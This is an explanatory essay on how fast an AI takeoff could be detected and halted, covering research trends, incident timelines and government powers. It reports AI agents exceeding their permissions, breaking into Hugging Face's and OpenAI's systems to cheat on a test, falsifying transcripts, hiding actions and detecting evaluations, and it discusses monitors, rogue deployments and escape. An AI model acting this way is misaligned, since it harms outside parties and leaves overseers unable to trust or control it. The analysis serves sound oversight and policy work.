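Models also need examples to learn from, and people may have to supply them. In mathematics and programming, a company can generate millions of problems, have a model attempt them, and train on the answers that pass an automatic check. That works less well for skills where results can't be checked quickly, such as choosing a research direction or running a very large computer cluster.

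In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former AI governance researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research itself depends on such skills. Much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough material would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects delays like this to stretch the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already finds that the supply of human experts limits the work. For example, building environments that teach a model to resist attacks requires people who are good at attacking models, and there are few such people.

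Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. A learning method that efficient is therefore possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to find one quickly, mostly using digital environments. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think models might get past a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by learning from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. They also expect frictions of some kind to end any runaway growth eventually, but say nobody knows when.

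The lack of data that Reed describes would add years if models needed that data to take over AI research. If they needed it only afterwards, as in Tadepalli's objection, the delay would help a halt less, because a system much better than its developers at AI research and hacking could be dangerous without knowing how to run a factory.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

If chips or data were already a serious brake, progress should have slowed in 2026. It sped up instead.

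METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, though models usually finish several times faster than people.

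*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the same rate, with no further acceleration, they would reach a working month in late summer 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

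The rate of doubling is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the older growth therefore required less improvement in ability than it seemed to. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the same is not true of the recent growth.

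A bigger problem is that the tasks are tidier than research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a similar acceleration. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. At the earlier rate, those five points would have taken more than four months. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly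 tied the new record, so the jump was not limited to one company. Still, a single jump is too little to establish a new trend. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled covers a whole year and uses an internal version of the same index, as Cotra notes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such trends with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters infer from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would put real research a year and a half behind the benchmarks at the current rate. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the lag could be longer. This would delay the start of a takeoff, but the takeoff could still be fast.

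METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, Lorica reports. That is less reassuring for believers in a software-only takeoff than it sounds, because research compute was probably growing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

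labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%, and takes this as a reason to limit research compute. If this estimate is right, new chips contributed substantially to the 2026 speedup, and progress would have been slower with a fixed stock of chips.

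## How long it takes to notice danger

If a fast takeoff lasts a year or less, people must notice the danger early in that period for a halt to work. A decision about the danger can be delayed at four steps: a sign has to appear, someone has to see it, someone has to understand what it means, and the news has to reach someone who can act.

Activation time begins when a sign of danger appears, and it includes the time taken to see the sign, understand it and pass it on. It does not include the wait for the sign, but if a danger grows for a month before any sign appears, there may be a month less warning time left.

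### Sixty-eight days at OpenAI

The best-documented example is the attack by OpenAI's agents that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents that should have been working separately on a cybersecurity test began to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own, mostly in an attempt to cheat on the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

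| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents | 0 |
| Late May | One team at OpenAI sees some of this activity | about 14 |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the messages, and they advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but its leaders miss the significance of the messages | 54 |
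| 10 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 59 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it | 70 |

OpenAI therefore needed 68 days from the first message to an effective alert, and nine days from the start of the attack. The worst of the break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, six days before that alert.

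Somebody saw a sign of the problem about two weeks into the 68 days. For the other 54 days, at least one team at OpenAI knew part of what was happening. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the messages existed or why they mattered, so they treated it as an ordinary security fault. Their staff closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The alert of 27 June is more troubling. The on-call staff traced it to the right test and found the agents' messages. They could have recommended stopping, but they advised that it wasn't necessary. The alarm had worked, so a more sensitive one would not have helped.

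OpenAI needed outside evidence even to link its agents to Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then.

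The 68-day figure counts from the first message, which was only a request for a missing file, and nobody would halt a company's research over that. Counting from the alert of 27 June gives 22 days, which is probably fairer because trained staff had the evidence in front of them by then. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's takeoff model, software doubles every eleven days, so it would double twice in 22 days and about six times in 68.

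Most of these dates also come from OpenAI itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent at the company. OpenAI limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation process, so they could study the attack but not how the company noticed it. OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out, so similar delays may have happened elsewhere without outsiders hearing about them.

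### What better monitoring would have saved

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They covered many of the company's large training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been at least nine days earlier than the alert that finally worked.

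The estimate may be too favourable because it applies to the monitors OpenAI was using in late August, after it had spent a month studying this incident. A page also helps only if the person who receives it acts on it, which did not happen in June.

OpenAI's new rules deal with that problem more directly. Besides pausing some of its training, the company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If the alert is among the most severe and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. They no longer have to understand an alert before acting on it, so they can pause first and then work out what happened, which took weeks in the summer. If everything works, the pause comes within an hour of the flag. However, the rule covers individual tests and training runs, and pausing one of those is far less disruptive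 than halting a company's research.

Fully understanding an incident will probably remain slow, but a decision to halt needs only the basic facts. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

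The agents did not raise the alarm either. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, according to Platformer.

Detection was much faster in a second incident. On 25 July, some agents began acting against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a security alert flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes, and all the runs had stopped within an hour. Out-Law News reports that the institute briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day.

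Nearly all of that three-day delay passed before anyone saw a sign of trouble. AISI had only 122 runs to check, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The people who read the alert had also set up the test, and OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had presumably made them quicker to believe that something serious had happened. The alert came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the agents. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI has since added live monitoring of its tests. A frontier company with the same practices could probably notice danger sooner than OpenAI did in July, but it would have far more activity to watch than AISI did.

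### Why governments would notice later still

Both incidents affected people outside the organisation, who could complain. The early part of a software-only takeoff might not affect anyone outside the company, because models would be doing AI research on the company's own computers.

Customers, independent researchers and officials can examine a model that a company has released, but not one it deploys only internally. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, the agents turned for several days to OpenAI's own network, where Hugging Face could not have noticed them.

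A government learns about internal models mainly from the companies. In May 2026, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, noted that no US federal framework required companies to accept independent assessment of the risks from their internal models. Deadlines for reporting incidents don't solve this problem, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

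METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside assessment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

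METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. This conclusion is about whether a rogue deployment would survive a serious effort to remove it, and gives no estimate of how many days it would take somebody to notice one and begin that effort. It is reassuring only if companies look hard and act on what they find, but three months later OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' messages and let the test continue.

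METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months. According to Platformer, Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, later predicted that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert and lasting rogue deployment within six months, by early 2027. If she is right, the delay before anyone sees a sign of danger could become longer than the takeoff.

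The METR exercise was too slow to serve as an alarm. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, and the report appeared in May. Participation was also voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, such as how hard to resist redactions. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

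### Models that suspect a test

Companies and governments also test models to find dangerous abilities or tendencies before they do damage. This works only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect. If it does, the test finds no danger, and the first real sign appears weeks or months later, when the company is already using the model internally.

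When a model identifies a possible test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because a cautious unsafe model could behave the same way as a safe one. However, a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. After its July incident, AISI could not say to what extent its agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. Staff who see an alarming result may therefore need more time to work out whether the model thought the situation was real.

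One remedy is to rely less on tests and watch what models do in their ordinary work. That is getting harder too, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had anticipated. OpenAI's monitors would have caught the July agents largely because those agents wrote down what they were doing in plain words. The nine days the monitors might have saved in that case therefore don't show how much time they would save with a model that writes down less.

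After the summer's incidents, companies moved quickly to lock down their test systems. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Stronger containment reduces the number of incidents but does little to shorten the time it takes to notice the ones that still happen.

### What evaluators inside the companies would shorten

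Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each frontier company. They would report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes station among a bank's employees.

Evaluators with an employee's access and a duty to report would probably have their largest effect on how quickly news travels. What one team at OpenAI had seen in late May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. Such an evaluator could have told those leaders, or a government if the terms of the job allowed. In the best case, that would have saved most of the 54 days.

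Evaluators might also understand a warning sign sooner, because a group that works with several companies sees more incidents than any one company does. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and that some of these agents had tried to hide what they had done. Someone who knew about those cases might have taken the messages of late May more seriously.

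Access to training could even let evaluators see the first sign of danger earlier. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it found that agents had probed off-limits systems and shared data without permission more and more often. An evaluator measuring those trends during training could have raised a concern before the July tests began.

Evaluators would help least with spotting signs of danger. A few people cannot read the output of tens of thousands of agents, so they would depend on the same automated monitors as the company's staff. If nobody had turned on the monitors for a test, an evaluator might notice that they were off, but would not see what the agents were doing.

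They would also need to be independent enough to say unwelcome things. METR's dependence on good relations already affects its judgement on visits of a few days, and the pressure would be greater on someone who shares an office with the people under scrutiny. And they would need to be able to reach someone with the power to overrule the on-call staff. On 27 June, an evaluator might have disagreed with those staff about letting the test continue, but that would have changed little unless such a person had answered the call.

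## How long governments take to decide

In 2026, governments took anywhere from one day to more than four months to decide what to do about a danger after officials learned of it.

| What officials learned of | Response | Time between | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, April | US Executive Order 14409, 2 June | five to nine weeks | No |
| A way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, 11 June | US export-control letter, 12 June | one day | Yes |
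| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, 21 July | Joint call by heads of state and government, 21 September | 62 days | No |
| The same attack | Britain's plan for a G20 agreement, 30 November | 132 days | No |

In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's takeoff model, software would double five or six times in 62 days and twelve times in 132 days. The one-day decision would allow much less growth, and it was also the only binding one. Whether a government could order a halt that quickly depends on why that decision was so fast.

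### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic first offered Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack. The firms were supposed to repair their own systems before hackers had similar tools.

By May the White House had drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its wider release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reported. After a twelve-day delay, he signed a version on 2 June that cut the review period to 30 days.

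Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

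All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or approval. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that developers still decide when to release a model. If officials found something alarming on the tenth day, they could ask the company to delay release, but the order would not let them require it. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a major developer could decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find some risks.

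The review is also tied to release, so it could miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the review. The review was still unfinished at the end of June, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Even if the agencies met their deadline, the government would have taken three to four months after Mythos to set up a voluntary review.

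### A decision in one day

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day.

The next day, at 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 5:30 p.m., the government sent a letter that put both models under export controls. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

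The government moved this quickly partly because the legal instrument already existed. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that such a letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Senior officials had also been worried for two months. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos, and the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Without that earlier worry, Amazon's warning might have led only to more discussion. Anthropic also complied within hours, so nobody had to wait for a court.

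The department decided quickly, but its evidence and legal authority were both questioned. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that other companies' models could do the same thing, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems. After about two and a half weeks of negotiation, the department allowed Fable 5 back for everyone and Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations.

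A company may do even better by suing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Federal judge Rita Lin suspended the label on 26 March while the case continued, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported that a court had struck down the blacklisting by early September.

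The June letter also did much less than a halt would, because it did not stop Anthropic's research. The controls covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so sending the same letter to every frontier company would probably slow some research, but American employees could continue working. Anthropic complained that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even a halt to deployments would leave companies free to develop new models and use them internally.

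### After the July attack

The first joint response from heads of state and government to the July attack was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call with Norway's prime minister, and 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by the time it was published, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders asked for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage the risks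 alone. But neither Finland nor Norway is home to a frontier developer, so their leaders could only ask for a halt.

Governments, researchers and AI companies went a little further in Paris on 9 November. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to warn each other of serious incidents.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a longer plan on 30 November. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. If G20 leaders sign the compact late in 2027, they will do so more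 than a year after the attack.

The compact also faces opposition. By early September the United States had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation, Faegre Drinker notes. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so British ministers may have to wait for the talks before they get new powers.

The US Congress has not given the government new powers either. Members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within about seven weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that before the November election, House Democrats were also preparing a select committee on AI that could compel testimony, in case they won the chamber. The new House does not meet until January, nearly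 six months after the attack.

### What the US could order now

In August the AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already make companies slow down, "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", although some of its proposals might need Congress. The simplest proposal would require companies to use all their compute for external inference, which would leave none for research.

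The events of June partly support this. The government got a company to obey within a day, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers just because the administration asked. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. But a company that stood to lose months of research would have a much stronger reason to sue than one that lost a product for a few weeks.

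It might also have a good case. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability. The president could try the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production towards national defence, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, not to restrict data centres. The reader also cited *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held, six to three, that an emergency economic law did not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. This is a commenter's argument, not a legal opinion, but it resembles Bullock's doubts about the June letter.

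The act might work better if the government used it to demand more of something, as the act intends, rather than to stop research directly. The government could order companies to use their chips to run existing models that find and fix flaws in the software of hospitals and banks. Research would then stop because no chips would be left for it. But a judge might recognize that this was the order's real aim, and the order would have to require far more repair work than anyone needed.

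New rules take longer. The same reader estimated that an ordinary agency rule takes 12 to 24 months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company accounting, passed about eight months after the collapse of Enron, which was unusually quick for a major regulatory law. Another reader replied that Congress can draft and pass emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Everyone could see that disaster, but the early part of a software-only takeoff might be visible only inside one company.

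In June, Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to block deployments that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was narrower. Politico published the draft on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

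In June the government acted first, and Anthropic could object only afterwards. Under the draft bill, the government would need to persuade a judge before acting, which might take days, or weeks if the company disputed the technical evidence. Having to prove that a catastrophe was "imminent" could cause a longer delay than the hearing. Officials who saw AI research speeding up could hardly prove that, and by the time they could, much of the warning time might be gone.

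| Power | Position in December 2026 | Likely time to use |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Used in June, but only restricts who may use a model | One day |
| Defense Production Act | In force, but untried for a halt | Days, until a court blocks it |
| Agency rule | Needs a law that fits | 12 to 24 months |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not law | Days to weeks |
| New act of Congress | Several proposals | Days after a visible disaster, otherwise many months |

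The times for the Defense Production Act and Anthropic's bill are guesses. The AI Futures Project is probably right that the White House could make the companies stop within days, but it is much less clear whether the stop would survive a lawsuit.

### Which delays preparation could remove

The delay caused by a lack of legal authority is the easiest to remove. Congress could pass a law now that sets out which work a halt would stop, who may order the halt and how long it may last, and then leave the law unused. Passing it might take a year or more, but this would not add to activation time if Congress finished before the first sign of danger.

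Missing information is harder to deal with, though state laws with reporting deadlines help a little. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies of that size.

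If both reporting periods had started with OpenAI's effective alert on 19 July, New York would have received its report by 22 July and California by 3 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have saved any time. The deadlines would matter more if nobody outside the company had noticed the incident. California's 15-day wait would then be longer than one doubling of software takes in Davidson and Houlden's middle case.

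Officials also need to understand the information they receive. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year and to let the center advise senior officials directly. In June the government and Anthropic argued over whether Amazon's discovery was serious. Experts who already knew the models might have settled that within hours, though a danger nobody had seen before might have taken them longer.

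A clear law would shorten court review, because a judge would have less to interpret. Congress could also let a halt take effect at once and require a court to review it within a few weeks. Abolishing the review would save little more time and would remove a protection against governments that use a halt to punish a company they dislike. That worry is realistic. Lin suspended the Pentagon's label, writing that the law did not allow officials to brand a company a potential saboteur "for expressing disagreement with the government".

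Preparation helps least with political disagreement, which probably caused most of the delay after July. OpenAI had already published the main facts, and presidents need no new legal authority to sign a joint statement, but they did need to agree on what to ask for. The Institute for Progress suggests agreeing in advance on thresholds that would trigger a slowdown. People who doubt that AI research will ever speed up dramatically might accept a rule they expect never to apply. This would settle part of the argument at a calmer time, but someone would still have to judge whether AI had crossed a threshold. A president who called off the signing of a voluntary order could also refuse to order a halt.

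### What agreement with China would take

A halt that includes China requires a second government to decide, and each side must believe that the other will stop. The AI Futures Project expects this to take longer than an American order, partly because the two governments would have to agree on who inspects the companies. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could check more precisely what the other was using them for. That would make the halt much more expensive, so the governments would take longer to decide.

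AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors could make an unapproved training run very hard to hide by reading a company's internal logs and messages, questioning its staff and visiting its data centres. This may be true, but both governments would have to let foreigners see their most valuable commercial and military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union began on-site missile inspections only in 1988, after decades of arms control talks.

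American officials would have their own questions first. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists some of them, including whether China could be hiding large data centres and whether the United States could risk slowing down for even a month if Chinese companies might steal its best model. Intelligence agencies could work on the answers now. The Institute for Progress also recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

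No binding agreement of this kind exists, so there is no record of how long one takes to negotiate. Since 20 mostly friendly countries took two months to produce a nonbinding statement, a binding deal between two rivals would probably take many months, even with a draft ready. The United States could halt before reaching a deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would then need about a year to catch up, and the two governments could negotiate during that year if American courts let the halt stand.

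## How long it takes to stop the work

In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for every user about four and a half hours after the Commerce Department sent its letter. This was fairly simple because a company knows which servers run its products. Halting research is harder because it means ending thousands of jobs that staff and AI agents have started, then checking that nobody has restarted them.

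### From the order to the last experiment

The table assumes an order that covers only American companies and lets existing models keep serving customers.

| Step | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The order reaches the companies | Minutes to hours | Guess; the June letter took effect the same evening |
| Large training runs end | Minutes to hours | Guess |
| Small experiments end | Hours to a few days | Guess |
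| AI agents stop doing research | An hour to several days | AISI ended 122 agent runs within an hour; the upper end is a guess |
| Auditors confirm the halt | About two weeks if they are already in place, otherwise months | A proposed two-week reporting period; the rest is a guess |

A large training run is the easiest kind of AI work to stop. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to overlook. The company regularly saves the partly trained model, so little work is lost if the run is interrupted. The most likely cause of delay is an executive asking for another week to finish the run.

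Small experiments are more scattered. Many people start them on many machines, some rented, and examining each could take days. Canceling every job that doesn't serve customers would be quicker, and staff could then apply to restart the harmless ones.

To stop the AI agents, a company has to cut off its internal accounts and find any jobs the agents have launched elsewhere. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in July, so this could take much longer than it took AISI. These steps would be enough only if the agents were still on the company's computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, MIRI, 2025) describes shutting down AI that has stayed inside data centres as fairly straightforward, but says that finding an AI that has escaped could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

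If every company obeys, the auditors add nothing to activation time. If one company cheats, its research continues until they catch it.

### Why ending the largest runs is not enough

If an order ended only the largest training runs, researchers and their AI agents could keep testing ideas on small models. Peter Barnett (2025) of MIRI catalogued 36 innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow this kind of progress dramatically, even if they were set at eight Nvidia H100 chips or at the amount of compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

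The catalogue covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required doubled each year, so a limit on compute might matter more in future. As Epoch AI has pointed out, some improvements that help large models a lot do little for small ones, so small experiments could miss them.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that stopping only large training runs would leave a "software overhang". If researchers improve their methods for six months while large runs are banned, the first run afterwards uses all the improvements at once, causing the burst of progress that the halt was supposed to prevent. In the meantime, China or anyone else could steal the unused methods.

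OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki acknowledges that this would miss advances made outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that scores badly on ordinary text because it never uses the letter Z.

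### Giving the chips to customers

The AI Futures Project therefore focuses on how chips are used. Its stopgap would give all compute to external inference, which would end training, experiments and internal agents' work at the same time. Any chips that customers don't need would have to sit idle.

After a halt, most of a company's chips might sit idle at first. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that spends 19% of its compute on serving customers and 64% on making its models more capable. To keep all its chips busy, its customers would have to use more than five times as much compute. Prices could fall to attract more use, but probably not within days.

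Some progress would continue even during a halt. A company could stockpile AI-generated training data, and its human engineers could keep finding ways to run models with less compute. When the halt ended, the same chips could run more AI researchers than before.

For the longer term, the project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and 25% on published safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective total for capabilities is about 10%.

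The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding which research counts as safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies would keep their best algorithms out of anything they had to publish, so the safety research might have little to do with their real models. The project would start with a 5% minimum, allow approved exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the minimum once the system worked.

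Outside or government auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the figures. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient. It is harder to verify that external inference is really external. A company could pay another firm to have models attempt tasks and grade the results, then buy the data back for training. The project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Lifland notes that researchers could also do their work with a competitor's public model. Auditors could not see this in their own company's computing records, and at the competitor it would look like ordinary customer use.

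### A cap on research compute

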